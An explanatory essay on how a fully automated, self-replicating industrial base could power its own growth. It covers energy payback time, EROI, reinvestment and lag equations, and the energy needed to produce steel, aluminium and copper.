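# Energy supply for a self-expanding automated industry

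## What energy closure means

An industrial base has energy closure when it produces all the energy it needs to run itself and to build more power supply. An industrial base is the set of mines, smelters, factories, vehicles and power plants that turns raw material into finished goods, including more machines. Every existing industrial base relies on human workers, and most take their power from a grid that people operate. The question is whether a base without human workers or a human-run grid could power itself and still have energy left over to grow.

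The term "energy closure" comes from the theory of self-replicating machines. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list matter, energy and information as the things a machine system must handle for itself before it can copy itself. On the energy side, they ask whether the system can "generate sufficient energy in the proper forms" to power its own construction. The form matters because an aluminium smelter needs direct current, a cement kiln needs heat at well over 1,000 °C, and a mining truck needs fuel or a charged battery, so a surplus of one form does not automatically cover a shortage of another. A closed system still takes in sunlight, ore and air, but it does not rely on outside suppliers.

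The engineering question dates from 1980, when a NASA summer study sketched a 100-ton "seed" factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon (Freitas and Gilbreath, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, 1982). Earlier theoretical work, chiefly by the mathematician John von Neumann, assumed a machine in a "sea" of free spare parts and did not address where the parts would come from. Since 2023 the question has returned in a debate about how fast an economy run by AI could grow. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tentatively estimates that a robot workforce would take about a year to double for the first time. It bases this estimate on the cost of factories and robots, with little separate treatment of energy.

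### Three conditions

Energy closure requires a positive energy balance, the ability to make the generating equipment, and the ability to keep a grid running. Writers on the subject often establish one of these and then treat all three as established.

A generator has a positive energy balance if it delivers more energy over its life than the base uses to build, supply and maintain it. Without that, every new generator would leave the base with less energy. The condition covers only lifetime totals, not when the energy arrives or whether the base knows how to build the generator.

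A system with surplus electricity must also be able to manufacture more generators. Freitas and Gilbreath's study divided this problem into questions that Freitas and Merkle repeat: can the system make all of the parts, can it make enough of them, and can it make them fast enough? For a solar farm, the parts include glass, silicon cells, copper cable and the inverters that convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current most machinery uses. If the system can't make one of these parts, expansion stops. Making the missing part takes new machines, which may themselves need parts the system can't make. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper first presented at a space conference in 2015, therefore treats standard parts as essential, since each distinct component requires a set of manufacturing processes.

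Early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that particular production systems could supply 90 to 96% of their own needs. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that an animal must eat because its body cannot make them. Microchips top most lists of these parts. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, so a base that imports a few ounces of chips can do without several tons of equipment. Importing chips makes sense for an early lunar factory supplied from Earth, but relying on imports is a serious weakness for a base that has lost its suppliers. Inverters and motor controllers contain semiconductors, so a base with abundant power could stop growing because it lacked a few kilograms of them.

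Freitas and Merkle argue that full closure is possible because the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently make more factories. This is sound as a proof of possibility but a poor guide to the automated case, since those factories employ millions of people and buy much of their equipment abroad. Their smaller example is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and made its own iron, steel, glass, tires and engines. The complex came close to closure in making cars, but it shipped cars and tractors, not the rolling mills and presses needed for a second River Rouge.

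Supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment, but solar panels produce nothing at night and equipment fails. A base could produce twice the energy it needs in a year and still have the metal in its smelters freeze every evening. The remedy is firming, which means adding storage, spare capacity or backup to make weather-dependent power continuous. The base also has to be able to restart its generators after a blackout without help from a neighbouring network. Both firming and restarting take material and energy.

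A system can meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. A country that imports its solar panels may have a healthy energy balance and a reliable grid without being able to make a single cell. A remote mine can have reliable power from diesel generators for decades while producing none of its own fuel.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used. The basic unit of energy is the joule, and a megajoule (MJ) is a million joules. The unit of power is the watt, which is one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour, or 3.6 MJ.

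A solar panel that yields 10 MJ of electricity a day, or about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, has an average output of 116 watts. Its label would show a higher figure, perhaps 580 watts, because manufacturers rate panels under full sun. The capacity factor is the average output divided by the maximum rated output, in this case 20%. It matters whenever someone describes a power supply by its rated output, because a gigawatt of solar panels delivers far less energy in a year than a gigawatt of plant that runs day and night.

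### Payback time and energy return

Embodied energy is all the energy used to make a product, from raw material to installation. If the embodied energy of the panel above is 100 MJ, the panel needs ten days to produce as much energy as went into it. Ten days is its energy payback time, T. (The 100 MJ is for easy arithmetic. A present-day panel takes far more.)

The International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme, IEA PVPS, maintains the standard rules for this calculation. In IEA PVPS's *Methodology Guidelines on Life Cycle Assessment of Photovoltaic* (2020), the formula amounts to

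T = (energy for materials, manufacture, transport, installation and disposal) ÷ (yearly output − yearly energy for operation and maintenance)

Energy payback time depends heavily on which energy inputs an analyst counts. The guidelines include the mounting, cables, inverters, foundations and fences, and even the lighting of the production halls. They exclude employees' commuting, administration, marketing and research. Leaving out commuting hardly matters for a base without people, but the robots and computers that replace the workers also use energy, and a payback time calculated for today's factories does not include it. The guidelines include manufacturing equipment only where data are available. Leaving it out makes little difference when a factory serves for decades, but it matters more in a base that expands quickly, which has to build new factories along with new panels.

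The boundary also excludes backup and storage. IEA PVPS treats intermittent supply as a matter for a whole utility or small grid, which is reasonable because no single technology meets demand at all times. A payback time calculated under these rules therefore reflects the energy balance but not the requirements of running a grid. For example, the ten-day panel might need a battery that takes another 50 MJ to make and wastes a tenth of the panel's output. Together they would take 150 MJ to make and deliver 9 MJ a day, raising the payback time to almost 17 days.

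A related measure is energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source produces over its lifetime divided by the energy used to build, run, dismantle and recycle it. An EROI above 1 means a positive energy balance. If the bare panel lasts 200 days, it produces 2,000 MJ for the 100 MJ used, an EROI of 20. When upkeep is small and energy output and input are measured in the same units, EROI equals lifetime divided by payback time.

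EROI does not measure speed, so it is easy to misuse in discussions of growth. A power plant that lasts 40 years and recovers the energy used to build it in two years also has an EROI of 20, but the base must wait those two years for the energy to build a second plant, compared with ten days for a second panel. The usual measure of speed is the doubling time, the time capacity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate λ, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by λ, so a base growing at 10% a year doubles in about seven years, and one growing at a rate of 1 per year doubles in a little over eight months. Unlike EROI, payback time sets an upper limit on λ.

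### Two ways of counting the same panel

Published payback times for solar power usually count primary energy, which is the fuel or heat needed to supply the energy used. A power station that burns coal or gas turns only part of the heat into electricity, so analysts credit each unit of electricity with the fuel that the existing grid would have used to produce it, usually about two to three units of primary energy. The alternative is to count delivered electricity, which is the electricity that reaches the user.

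A solar farm's energy payback time depends on whether its output is counted as electricity or as the primary energy the grid would need to generate that electricity. IEA PVPS's *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021) give the example of a ground-mounted solar farm in a region of average sunshine. Each square metre takes 3,130 MJ of primary energy over its life, nearly all of it at the start, and produces about 880 MJ of electricity a year for 30 years. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a payback time of about three and a half years. But the example assumes a grid that turns 30% of its primary energy into electricity, so 880 MJ of electricity is equivalent to about 2,930 MJ of primary energy, and the payback time falls to 1.1 years. The EROI is 8.5 by the first method and 28 by the second.

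Neither figure quite fits an isolated base. The shorter one counts fuel saved in power stations, which the base does not have. It also depends on the grid's efficiency. If that rose from 30 to 60%, the 1.1 years would become 2.1, even though the panels and the energy put into them were unchanged. The longer figure compares primary energy input with electricity output. IEA PVPS warns that when an EROI mixes the two, a value above 1 no longer simply means a net gain.

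For a base that runs on its own electricity, a fairer payback time counts the electricity it would need to make the panels. If all 3,130 MJ had gone into generating electricity for the factories, they would have received only about 940 MJ, and the payback time would be 1.1 years by either method. If all of it was fuel burned for heat, and the base has to replace each joule with a joule of electricity, the payback time is the full three and a half years. With an even split it is about 2.3 years. Joule-for-joule replacement is a simplification, because an electric motor needs less energy than the diesel engine it replaces, while replacing coal in ironmaking with hydrogen made from electricity involves conversion losses. Still, as a working rule, where at least half of the energy for making a generator now comes from fuel burned directly, the payback time in delivered electricity is roughly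 two to three times the published primary-energy figure.

The energy balance stays positive under either convention. For coal-fired electricity, IEA PVPS calculates an EROI of 3.5 with the output counted as electricity and 12 with it counted as primary energy, lower than the solar figures but well above 1. This ratio excludes the energy in the coal itself. Each kilogram in the example holds 25.2 MJ, but the investment side counts only the roughly 2.4 MJ spent on mining and delivering it and on building and running the plant. Almost all of that 2.4 MJ goes to the fuel supply, so a coal-fired base would need working mines and transport for as long as it ran. Its EROI would not show how long the coal would last.

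## How payback time limits the growth rate

A self-powered base can build new generators only with energy from the generators it already has. Suppose those generators produce P units of energy a year, and the base puts a share f of that output into building more of them. With a payback time of T years, a generator that produces one unit a year takes T units to build. Spending fP units a year therefore adds fP/T to the yearly output. If a fraction δ of capacity wears out each year, the base also loses δP. The net gain is (f/T − δ)P. Because the gain is proportional to P, output grows exponentially, at the rate

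λ = f/T − δ

If the payback time is one year and wear is ignored, a base that reinvests all its energy grows at a rate of 1 per year and doubles its capacity in 0.69 years. Doubling takes less time than payback because each new generator supplies energy for building more as soon as it runs. But such a base would have no energy left for anything except building power plants. If it reinvests 30% and uses the rest to run robots, computers and other industry, it doubles in about 2.3 years.

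Ignoring wear is reasonable for long-lived equipment in a fast-growing fleet. A fleet of constant size whose panels last 30 years has to replace about 3% of them every year, but a growing fleet only has to replace the few installed 30 years earlier. *A short review and discussion about the limiting factors* (Kratzenberg, Zürn and Rüther, 2021) projects that solar capacity in 2032 will be about 12,000 times the 2002 level, so replacing the panels of 2002 would take a negligible share of production. The projection assumes that exponential growth continues, but replacement would be a small share even if the exact figure were different. Inverters last only 10 to 15 years, but a fleet growing at 0.3 per year becomes 20 times larger in ten years, so replacing the oldest inverters still takes a small share of production.

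The exponential form also assumes that everything else needed to make generators grows along with the energy supply. This assumption can fail if panel factories need human workers. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) uses a theoretical economic model to study this problem and finds two ways for solar power to drive lasting growth in output per person. In the first, energy can replace the other inputs to panel-making, and the energy return is high enough. In the second, robots make the panels, and robots and energy are enough to make more robots. A fully automated industrial base is the second case.

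### The delay before first output

So far a new generator has started producing at the moment the base spends the energy on it. In practice the base smelts the metal and ships the parts weeks or years before the plant delivers anything. The average gap is the lag, τ. Plants that start up today were paid for, in energy, by the smaller fleet of τ years ago. At a growth rate of λ, that fleet had only exp(−λτ) times today's output, where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Leaving out wear, the growth rate is therefore (f/T)·exp(−λτ), or

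λT·exp(λτ) = f

With T at one year, a lag of half a year and full reinvestment, λ is about 0.70. At that rate the fleet grows by a factor of 1.42 in half a year, and 0.70 × 1.42 is about 1, as the equation requires. The lag raises the doubling time from 0.69 years to about one year. It slows a base that reinvests 30% proportionally less, raising its doubling time from 2.3 to 2.6 years, because its fleet grows less while the new plant is under construction.

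Using an average lag slightly overstates growth. If the base uses half of the energy a full year before start-up and the other half just before it, the average lag is still half a year, but the growth rate λ falls to about 0.68. Using energy early slows a fast-growing base more because it has much less energy available at the start of a project than at the end.

The lag depends on the type of plant and on when its transmission line is ready. Kratzenberg and his co-authors note that builders pour a large hydroelectric dam in layers over several years, but can install the many units of a wind or solar plant in parallel. However, they also note that finished wind and solar plants can stand idle for many months when the transmission line is late. By then builders have used nearly all of the energy needed for the plant, so the wait applies to almost the whole energy investment.

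### Energy for the factories

In a base that doubles every year most of the factories are new, so the energy used to build them counts heavily. Damon Binder, a physicist whose series on an AI-driven industrial explosion is the subject of Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, accounts for the factories with a second term. For a base that reinvests all its output and has no lag, his equation is

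λT + λ²S = 1

Here T is the payback time the generators would have if factories took no energy to build, and S represents the energy needed for the factories. At a growth rate of λ, the base adds λP of output a year, and making those generators takes λPT of energy a year. That energy passes through the factories. If a factory takes b years to handle as much energy as went into building it, the existing factories embody b × λPT. The factories must also grow at the rate λ, so each year the base uses λ times that amount, or λ²PTb, to build more of them. Adding the energy for generators and factories, setting the total equal to P and dividing by P gives Binder's equation, with S equal to T × b.

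Smelting, cell-making and assembly have different values of b. In designs meant to last only a year, Binder puts b at 16 days for an aluminium smelting cell and 151 days for a plant that makes silicon power devices. A full calculation of S therefore multiplies each step's part of T by that step's b and adds the results.

If b averages half a year and T is one year, then S is 0.5, λ is about 0.73, and the factories take 27% of the base's output. If the generators' payback time falls to a tenth of a year, about five weeks, with the same kind of factory, λ rises to about 3.6 and the factories take 64% of the output. Without factories, λ would be 10 at that payback time.

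The factories' share rises because growth shortens the average time they have been running. In a base growing at rate λ per year, the average factory is 1/λ years old. At a rate of 3.6, that is a little over three months, so the average factory has handled slightly more than half as much energy as it took to build.

The table gives doubling times, in years, for a base that reinvests everything. The lag and the factories' b are each half a year. Where both apply, the lag covers the energy for the factories as well as the generators.

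| Included in the calculation | Payback time 1 year | Payback time 0.1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators only | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Generators and lag | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Generators and factories | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Generators, factories and lag | 1.2 | 0.36 |

Cutting the payback time to a tenth makes growth ten times faster in the first row but only about three times faster in the last. Past a certain point, quicker construction and lighter factories speed up a base's growth more than better panels do.

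Calculations that leave out these delays can be too optimistic even when their arithmetic is correct. *The Energy Question Has an Easy Solution*, a page by the open-source machinery project Open Source Ecology, starts with one megawatt of solar panels, a payback time of half a year and a reinvested share of one half. It reaches enough power to replace the world's energy supply in about 17 years. The arithmetic is correct, since λ is 1 per year and 17 years of growth at that rate turn one megawatt into about 24 million. With a lag of half a year, the same growth takes 24 years, and with the factories from the table it takes 29. The page describes capital and manufacturing scale-up as more limiting than energy.

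### Why a high EROI can go with slow growth

EROI determines whether a base can grow at all. If generators last L years, a base of constant size has to replace about 1/L of them each year, so growth requires f/T to exceed 1/L. Since EROI is roughly L/T, this means f × EROI must exceed 1. A source with an EROI of 20 therefore needs 5% of its own output to maintain its capacity. EROI alone does not determine how fast the remaining 95% could expand that capacity.

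The 40-year power plant and the ten-day panel described earlier both have an EROI of 20. With full reinvestment and no lag, and ignoring wear, the plant's capacity doubles in about 1.4 years and the panel's in about a week. A source with a lower EROI can even grow faster than one with a higher EROI. A flimsy panel with a two-year life and a ten-week payback time has an EROI of only about 10, yet its capacity could double in under two months, even allowing for wear, which is much faster than the power plant's. Once growth stops, however, a base that relies on these panels must use a tenth of its output for replacements, compared with a twentieth for the power plant.

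Lifetime EROI is a static measure because it does not depend on when the energy arrives. Lemoine uses a dynamic measure, which adds the energy invested in new supply during a period to the resulting increase in supply, then divides the sum by the energy invested. Energy remains for other uses only if this ratio exceeds one plus the growth rate of the energy supply. In the notation used here, the ratio equals 1 + λ/f, or 1 + 1/T when there is no wear or lag. A solar farm with a payback time of one year and a life of 30 years has a static EROI of 30, but its dynamic return over one year is 2.

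The choice of system boundary also affects dynamic returns. Jarvis, in *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society*, applies a simple model to the whole world economy because he considers energy and economic systems too entangled for a smaller boundary. He associates the long-run growth in primary energy use, about 2.5% a year, with a 2:1 return on infrastructure and a time constant of 40 years. These figures are consistent with a net gain of one unit per unit invested, spread over 40 years, or 2.5% a year. Because the world economy spends most of its energy on people, this rate is not an upper limit for an automated industry, but it shows how slow growth can be when the investment includes far more than generators.

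### Energy cannibalism

An industry that builds generators can grow faster than 1/T if it takes energy from elsewhere. Its new plants then require so much energy that the industry as a whole uses up the output of existing power plants, an effect known as energy cannibalism. The engineer Joshua Pearce wrote a series of papers on this effect because of its importance for climate policy. *Energy cannibalism* (No Tech Magazine, 2012) summarises the rule that a low-carbon technology reduces emissions during its expansion only if it grows more slowly than the inverse of its payback time. With a payback time of five years, the limit is 20% a year. In a 2008 paper on nuclear power, Pearce compared a required growth rate of 10.5% a year with a limit of about 10%, which corresponds to a payback time of ten years.

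The rule for emissions is looser than the rule for energy. A solar panel made with hydroelectric power can displace coal from its first day, whatever the industry's growth rate, while a panel made with coal power must first offset the emissions from its manufacture. In either case, the industry consumes more energy than it produces when λT is greater than 1.

A group of generators can look like a net energy sink during rapid growth even though each one performs well, as Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) point out in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*. They distinguish a critical growth rate, at which the group supplies no net energy, from a lower optimum rate, at which it supplies the most.

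In the simple model the critical rate is 1/T, and the best share of output to reinvest depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose T is one year and the planner wants to maximize a base's surplus power five years from now while keeping the reinvested share constant. Reinvesting half of the output would produce a surplus of six times the base's original output, and reinvesting 80% would produce almost 11 times. Reinvesting everything would produce a much larger fleet but no surplus until the base stopped building.

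### The solar industry as a test

Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University applied this accounting to the world's solar industry in a 2013 paper. They used published estimates of the energy needed to make and install panels, which had fallen over time, to calculate how much energy the industry's expansion consumed each year. They compared this with the electricity from all the panels in operation. The data covered silicon panels and the main thin-film types, which together made up 99% of installed panels.

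The photovoltaic industry had run an energy deficit since 2000. In about 2008 it consumed 75% more energy than it produced, a reinvested share of 1.75, according to Stanford's report on the research, *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013). By 2012 its output had probably overtaken its consumption, though The NESS (2013), a science blog, reports that Dale and Benson put the chance of a crossover in 2012 at 50%. *Making Good Energy Choices* (Benson, 2016) gives a range of 2012 to 2014.

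Even after the industry's yearly output overtook its consumption, it still had to make up the deficits of earlier years, which the 2013 analysis projected would take until some time between 2015 and 2020. Low-tech Magazine (2015) argued that the industry's cumulative energy balance was negative and blamed the choice of places to make and install panels. This appears to conflict with the 2013 analysis, but the cumulative balance could well have been negative in 2015 while the yearly balance was positive. Dale's observation that Germany had about 40% of installed capacity and not much sun also supports the criticism of location. A sunnier site raises yearly output, which shortens the payback time and so raises the growth rate at which a deficit begins.

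In Dale and Benson's projections, the reinvested share depends strongly on payback time. If solar power had kept growing at its rate at the time, panels would have supplied about 10% of the world's electricity by 2020. If the payback time had stayed at its 2013 level, making and installing new panels would have taken about 9% of the world's electricity, or nine-tenths of what the panels produced. If the energy needed per panel had kept falling at its established rate, the figure would have been under 2%, or less than a fifth of their output.

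Solar grew more slowly than in that scenario. RenewEconomy's *Solar keeps on getting better*, using figures from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute, reports growth of 34% a year from 2010 to 2020, by which time solar supplied about 3.2% of the world's electricity. It gives a payback time of a year or less for typical systems. Growth of 34% a year is a continuous rate of 0.29, so with a payback time of one year the industry's reinvested share is about 29%. If growth has since slowed to about 27% a year, the continuous rate is 0.24 and the share is about 24%. A half-year lag would raise that share to about 27%.

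On those numbers, the industry could grow about four times as fast before it used all its own output. But a payback time near one year normally counts primary energy. Counted in delivered electricity, the payback time could be two to three times as long. A solar industry growing at its present rate of 27% on its own electricity would then have to reinvest 48 to 72% of its output, leaving as little as 28% for everything else.

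### Growing without an outside grid

In 2008 the solar industry could use 1.75 units of energy for each unit its panels produced because grids and fuel suppliers provided the difference, mostly from fossil fuels. If it had run only on its own panels, it could have grown at most 57% as fast, even if it had sold no electricity. The grid also took the panels' output at midday and ran the silicon furnaces at night, so the panels did not have to produce power when the factories used it.

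An isolated base can cover an energy deficit only from its own stocks. Suppose its payback time is one year and it tries to grow at a rate of 1.5 per year, ignoring lag and factories. It then needs 50% more energy than it produces. A fuel reserve equal to two years of its initial output, counted in the same units, would cover the difference for about 1.3 years. By then capacity would be seven times larger, and the deficit would be three and a half times the base's original output. Once the reserve ran out, the growth rate would have to fall to 1 per year or below. Doubling the reserve would extend the faster growth by less than five months.

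A coal or gas field can extend this period, since the fuel in the ground may hold far more energy than any tank. The base still has to build mines, wells and power stations quickly enough to use it, and those have their own payback times and lags. Imported equipment has much the same effect as imported fuel. If an outside supplier provides finished inverters, the base doesn't spend its own energy making them, so it can expand faster than the payback time of a complete solar farm would allow. When deliveries stop, the base has to learn to make inverters and supply the energy for making them.

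## Energy needed to make steel, aluminium, copper and cement

Materials account for much of the energy that sets a generator's payback time. Most power plants contain steel, aluminium, copper and concrete, and so do the mines and factories that supply them. (Solar panels also need silicon and glass, which have energy costs of their own.)

The usual unit for this energy is the gigajoule (GJ) per tonne. A gigajoule is a billion joules, about the energy in 28 litres of diesel, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity is 3.6 GJ. The thermodynamic minimum for a material is the least work that could turn the raw material into the product at room temperature. Chemists call this the change in Gibbs free energy, and no technology can go below it.

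### Why a growing base needs ore

Melting scrap takes far less energy than starting from ore. Based on 2019 data, the IEA estimates that producing a tonne of new aluminium takes about ten times as much energy as producing a tonne of recycled aluminium. For copper, recycling saves more than 80% of the energy when the scrap is clean and uniform, according to *The Materials Science behind Sustainable Metals and Alloys*.

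A fast-growing base cannot rely on scrap for its metal because most of that metal is still in use. If the base grows at rate λ and its equipment lasts L years, the equipment that wears out today was built when demand was exp(−λL) times its present level. If the base recovers a share r of the metal in that equipment, scrap can meet at most a share r·exp(−λL) of demand. A base that grows at 0.3 per year and uses equipment for 20 years could get only 0.25% of its metal from worn-out equipment, even if it recovered all the metal in it. If the base doubled every year, the share would be about one part in a million.

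Even ordinary growth rates greatly limit the share of steel that can be made from scrap. World steel output grew by only 2.4% a year between 1985 and 2025, from 719 million tonnes, according to the industry association worldsteel (2026), to 1,849 million tonnes, according to its *Energy use in the steel industry*. If steel stayed in use for 40 years and all of it was then recycled, old products could have supplied no more than 39% of the steel made in 2025.

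Recycled metal has a similar share of the aluminium and copper markets. It makes up 36% of aluminium production, according to the World Economic Forum's *Aluminium industry net zero tracker 2024* (2024). For copper, *Moisture Determination for Fine-Sized Copper Ore by Computer Vision and Thermovision Methods* gives 30% in 2019, after more than a century in which copper use grew by about 3.4% a year. Philibert and Arndt (2025), in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply*, put the share at a third in 2023 and do not expect it to rise until demand levels off. Published shares can also include factory offcuts, which add nothing to the total supply because they are newly smelted metal going straight back to the furnace.

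A base on Earth could also scrap existing bridges, ships and buildings, but this would help only until the stock ran out. If the stock of steel equalled 20 years of present world output, a base whose steel production started at the present world level and grew at a rate of 1 per year would use it up in about three years.

A growing base has to get nearly all its metal from ore if its equipment has a normal lifespan. But if the base doubles every year and its panels and cables last only one year, worn-out equipment can supply up to half of the metal it needs. Designs that use less material but wear out sooner therefore have a second advantage, provided the base can collect and sort the scrap quickly.

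### Steel

Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, so making iron means removing oxygen, a process called reduction. The minimum energy needed for this is about 6.6 GJ per tonne of iron.

Most steelworks use a blast furnace. Ovens first bake coal without air to make coke, a hard, porous form of carbon. In the furnace, the coke burns to carbon monoxide, which takes the oxygen from the ore, and the iron melts and absorbs some carbon. A second vessel, the basic oxygen furnace, then blows oxygen through the liquid iron to burn off most of the carbon. According to *Iron and steel*, by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), this route accounted for 72% of world production and used about 24.2 GJ per tonne in 2023, between three and four times the minimum.

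The worldwide average across all routes was 20.95 GJ in 2024, which is lower because it includes steel made from scrap. The average has fallen from about 50 GJ in the 1960s, according to worldsteel. Progress has since slowed, and worldsteel's *Sustainability Indicators 2025* (2025) lists 21.01 GJ for 2022 and 21.30 GJ for 2023.

Coal supplies 70 to 80% of the energy in the blast furnace route and electricity only 10 to 15%. If the electricity share counts delivered energy, it amounts to 0.7 to 1.0 MWh per tonne. Reduction in the blast furnace takes the most energy, using up to three-quarters of the energy in the coking coal. The coke removes the oxygen, supplies heat, and holds up the column of ore so that gas can pass through. The leftover gases provide more than 60% of a typical plant's energy, so a steelworks that stops using coke also loses most of its fuel for other steps.

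The leading replacement is hydrogen. Pellets of ore pass down a shaft furnace, where hot hydrogen takes the oxygen and leaves as steam. The iron stays solid, and an electric arc furnace melts it into steel. The electricity this takes follows from the chemistry:

Fe₂O₃ + 3 H₂ → 2 Fe + 3 H₂O

Three molecules of hydrogen free two atoms of iron, so a tonne of iron takes 54 kg of hydrogen. An electrolyser, which splits water with an electric current, uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so making the hydrogen takes 2.7 MWh. Heating the gas and ore takes roughly 0.3 MWh, baking the pellets 0.2 MWh and melting the iron 0.5 MWh. The total is about 3.7 MWh, or 13 GJ, per tonne of steel.

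This is around four times as much electricity as the blast furnace route uses, but only a little over half as much total energy. Electrolysis loses energy, but the blast furnace loses more because much of the coal's energy leaves in unburned carbon monoxide. Replacing coal in ironmaking therefore takes well under one joule of electricity per joule of coal.

Most of the equipment for the hydrogen route is in commercial use. Shaft furnaces have run on natural gas for decades, and arc furnaces melt scrap worldwide. Industry lacks experience of running shaft furnaces on hydrogen at full scale, with electrolysers large enough to supply them. As of May 2026, worldsteel described steelmakers as experimenting with hydrogen and developing some new plants for it. Direct electrolysis of iron ore, which needs no hydrogen, is at an earlier stage.

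Shaft furnaces leave the rocky impurities in the iron, so they also need either better ore than blast furnaces use or an extra melting step. The steel still needs a few kilograms of carbon per tonne, but a base could get that much from biomass or carbon dioxide. A base with its own coal mine could keep using blast furnaces, at least until the coal ran short.

### Aluminium

Aluminium binds oxygen much more strongly than iron does, so separating the two takes at least about 29 GJ per tonne of aluminium, more than four times the minimum for iron.

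Aluminium production begins with bauxite, a reddish ore. A refinery dissolves the ore's aluminium compounds in hot caustic soda under pressure, filters out the remaining rock, and lets aluminium hydroxide crystallise from the liquid. It then roasts the crystals at about 1,000 °C to drive off water, leaving alumina, a white powder of pure aluminium oxide. AL Circle's *Alumina refining fuel consumption hit 1 million TJ in 2024* reports, using International Aluminium Institute data, that the world's refineries used 1,188,250 terajoules to make 138.59 million tonnes of alumina in 2024. That is 8.6 GJ per tonne of alumina. A tonne of aluminium takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina, so refining adds about 16 GJ per tonne of aluminium, nearly all of it as heat.

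Smelting takes far more energy. In the Hall-Héroult process, alumina dissolves in a bath of molten salts at about 960 °C, and an electric current separates the aluminium from the oxygen. The aluminium sinks to the bottom. The oxygen reacts with the anodes, the carbon blocks that carry the current into the bath, and leaves as carbon dioxide. This consumes about 0.4 tonnes of carbon per tonne of aluminium.

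The electricity use depends on the cell's voltage V and its current efficiency η, the share of the current that ends up producing metal:

electricity (MWh per tonne) = 2.98 × V ÷ η

A modern aluminium smelting cell runs at about 4.2 volts with a current efficiency of 94%, so it uses 13.3 MWh per tonne of aluminium. The reaction needs only about 1.2 volts. Most of the rest overcomes electrical resistance and turns into heat, which keeps the bath molten. Converting the grid's alternating current to direct current and running pumps and pollution controls brings the total to about 14 MWh, or 50 GJ, per tonne. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* statistics include these extras but leave out casting and anode-making.

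Kermeli, Crijns-Graus and Worrell report that smelting used 21 MWh of electricity per tonne of aluminium in the 1950s, 17 MWh in the 1980s and 14.8 MWh in the early 2010s. They attribute 70% of the energy used to make new aluminium to smelting and 27% to refining. The World Economic Forum's *Aluminium industry net zero tracker* gives a total of about 70 GJ per tonne, close to the sum of the figures for refining and smelting. Counting the carbon in the anodes as fuel adds about 12 GJ per tonne.

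Burning the carbon anode supplies part of the energy for splitting the alumina, which lowers the minimum electricity needed from about 29 GJ per tonne of aluminium to 18. Inert anodes, made of metal alloys or ceramics, do not burn, so the cell releases pure oxygen and needs about one more volt. *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems* (2022), a model of Germany's energy transition, assumes 15.6 MWh of electricity, 3.4 MWh of coke and 0.7 MWh of heat per tonne with carbon anodes, and 19.5 MWh of electricity with inert ones. The totals are almost equal, but an all-electric base would have to generate the whole amount as electricity.

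Aluminium smelters make their anodes from petroleum coke and coal-tar pitch, so a base without oil refineries may need inert anodes instead. Two large producers, Alcoa and Rio Tinto, have been developing these in a joint venture since 2018. In 2023 the World Economic Forum did not expect the technology to be commercial until after 2030. It is hard to find a material that conducts well and survives for years in a bath that dissolves most oxides.

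Refining is less of a problem because the fuel supplies only heat. Electric boilers can raise the steam and compressors can recover waste steam, though roasting at 1,000 °C is harder to electrify. The Australian Aluminium Council's *Alumina* (2026) still listed low-emission refining as an emerging technology in July 2026. An isolated base could manage with plain electric heating, using about one joule of electricity for each joule of fuel replaced.

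### Copper

Unlike steel and aluminium, copper takes almost no energy to separate chemically from its ore. Most copper ore contains copper sulphide, and burning off the sulphur releases more energy than it takes to free the metal, so the thermodynamic minimum is below zero. The energy goes into moving and crushing rock. Philibert and Arndt put the average share of copper in the ore, called the ore grade, at 0.58%.

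A copper mine blasts the rock, hauls it out, and crushes and grinds it to grains less than a tenth of a millimetre across. The powder then goes into tanks of water, chemicals and air bubbles, where the copper minerals stick to the bubbles and float to the surface. This step, called flotation, produces a concentrate that is 20 to 30% copper. A smelter burns off the sulphur and melts the copper, and electrolysis purifies it.

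Rötzer and Schmidt (2020), in *Historical, Current, and Future Energy Demand from Global Copper Production*, modelled each step of production for the 1930s, the 1970s and about 2010. They count primary energy and exclude the energy for building the mine. For 2010, with an ore grade of 0.7%, they find a total of 69 GJ per tonne of copper, of which smelting and refining take 16 GJ. Mining takes 136 MJ per tonne of ore, and crushing, grinding and flotation take 167 MJ. These figures imply about 175 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper, so mining accounts for roughly 24 GJ of the total, and crushing, grinding and flotation for 29 GJ.

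Other estimates of the share of energy used for crushing and grinding vary with what they include. *Model and simulator of inlet air flow in grinding installation* gives 30 to 50% of a plant's energy for crushing, grinding and particle separation. It also puts the amount of copper ore ground in one year at over 3.2 billion tonnes. *Mining legacy processes setting the industry behind in sustainability targets*, which reports on a review of more than 40 studies of copper, gold, iron ore, nickel and lithium mines, gives 25%.

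The energy needed to grind ore is roughly proportional to one divided by the square root of the final grain size, an empirical rule known as Bond's law. Halving the final grain size therefore takes about 41% more energy. Poorer ores often hold their copper in smaller grains, so they often need finer grinding.

Smelting takes about the same energy per tonne of copper whatever the ore, but the energy for mining and grinding rises as the grade falls, because each tonne of metal needs more rock. With Rötzer and Schmidt's figures for 2010, the total is roughly

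energy (GJ per tonne) = 16 + 37 ÷ grade (in %)

At a grade of 0.5%, the simple formula gives 90 GJ and the full model gives 89 GJ. If the mines also become deeper and remove more waste rock, the full model gives 97 GJ. At a grade of 0.25%, the simple formula gives 164 GJ.

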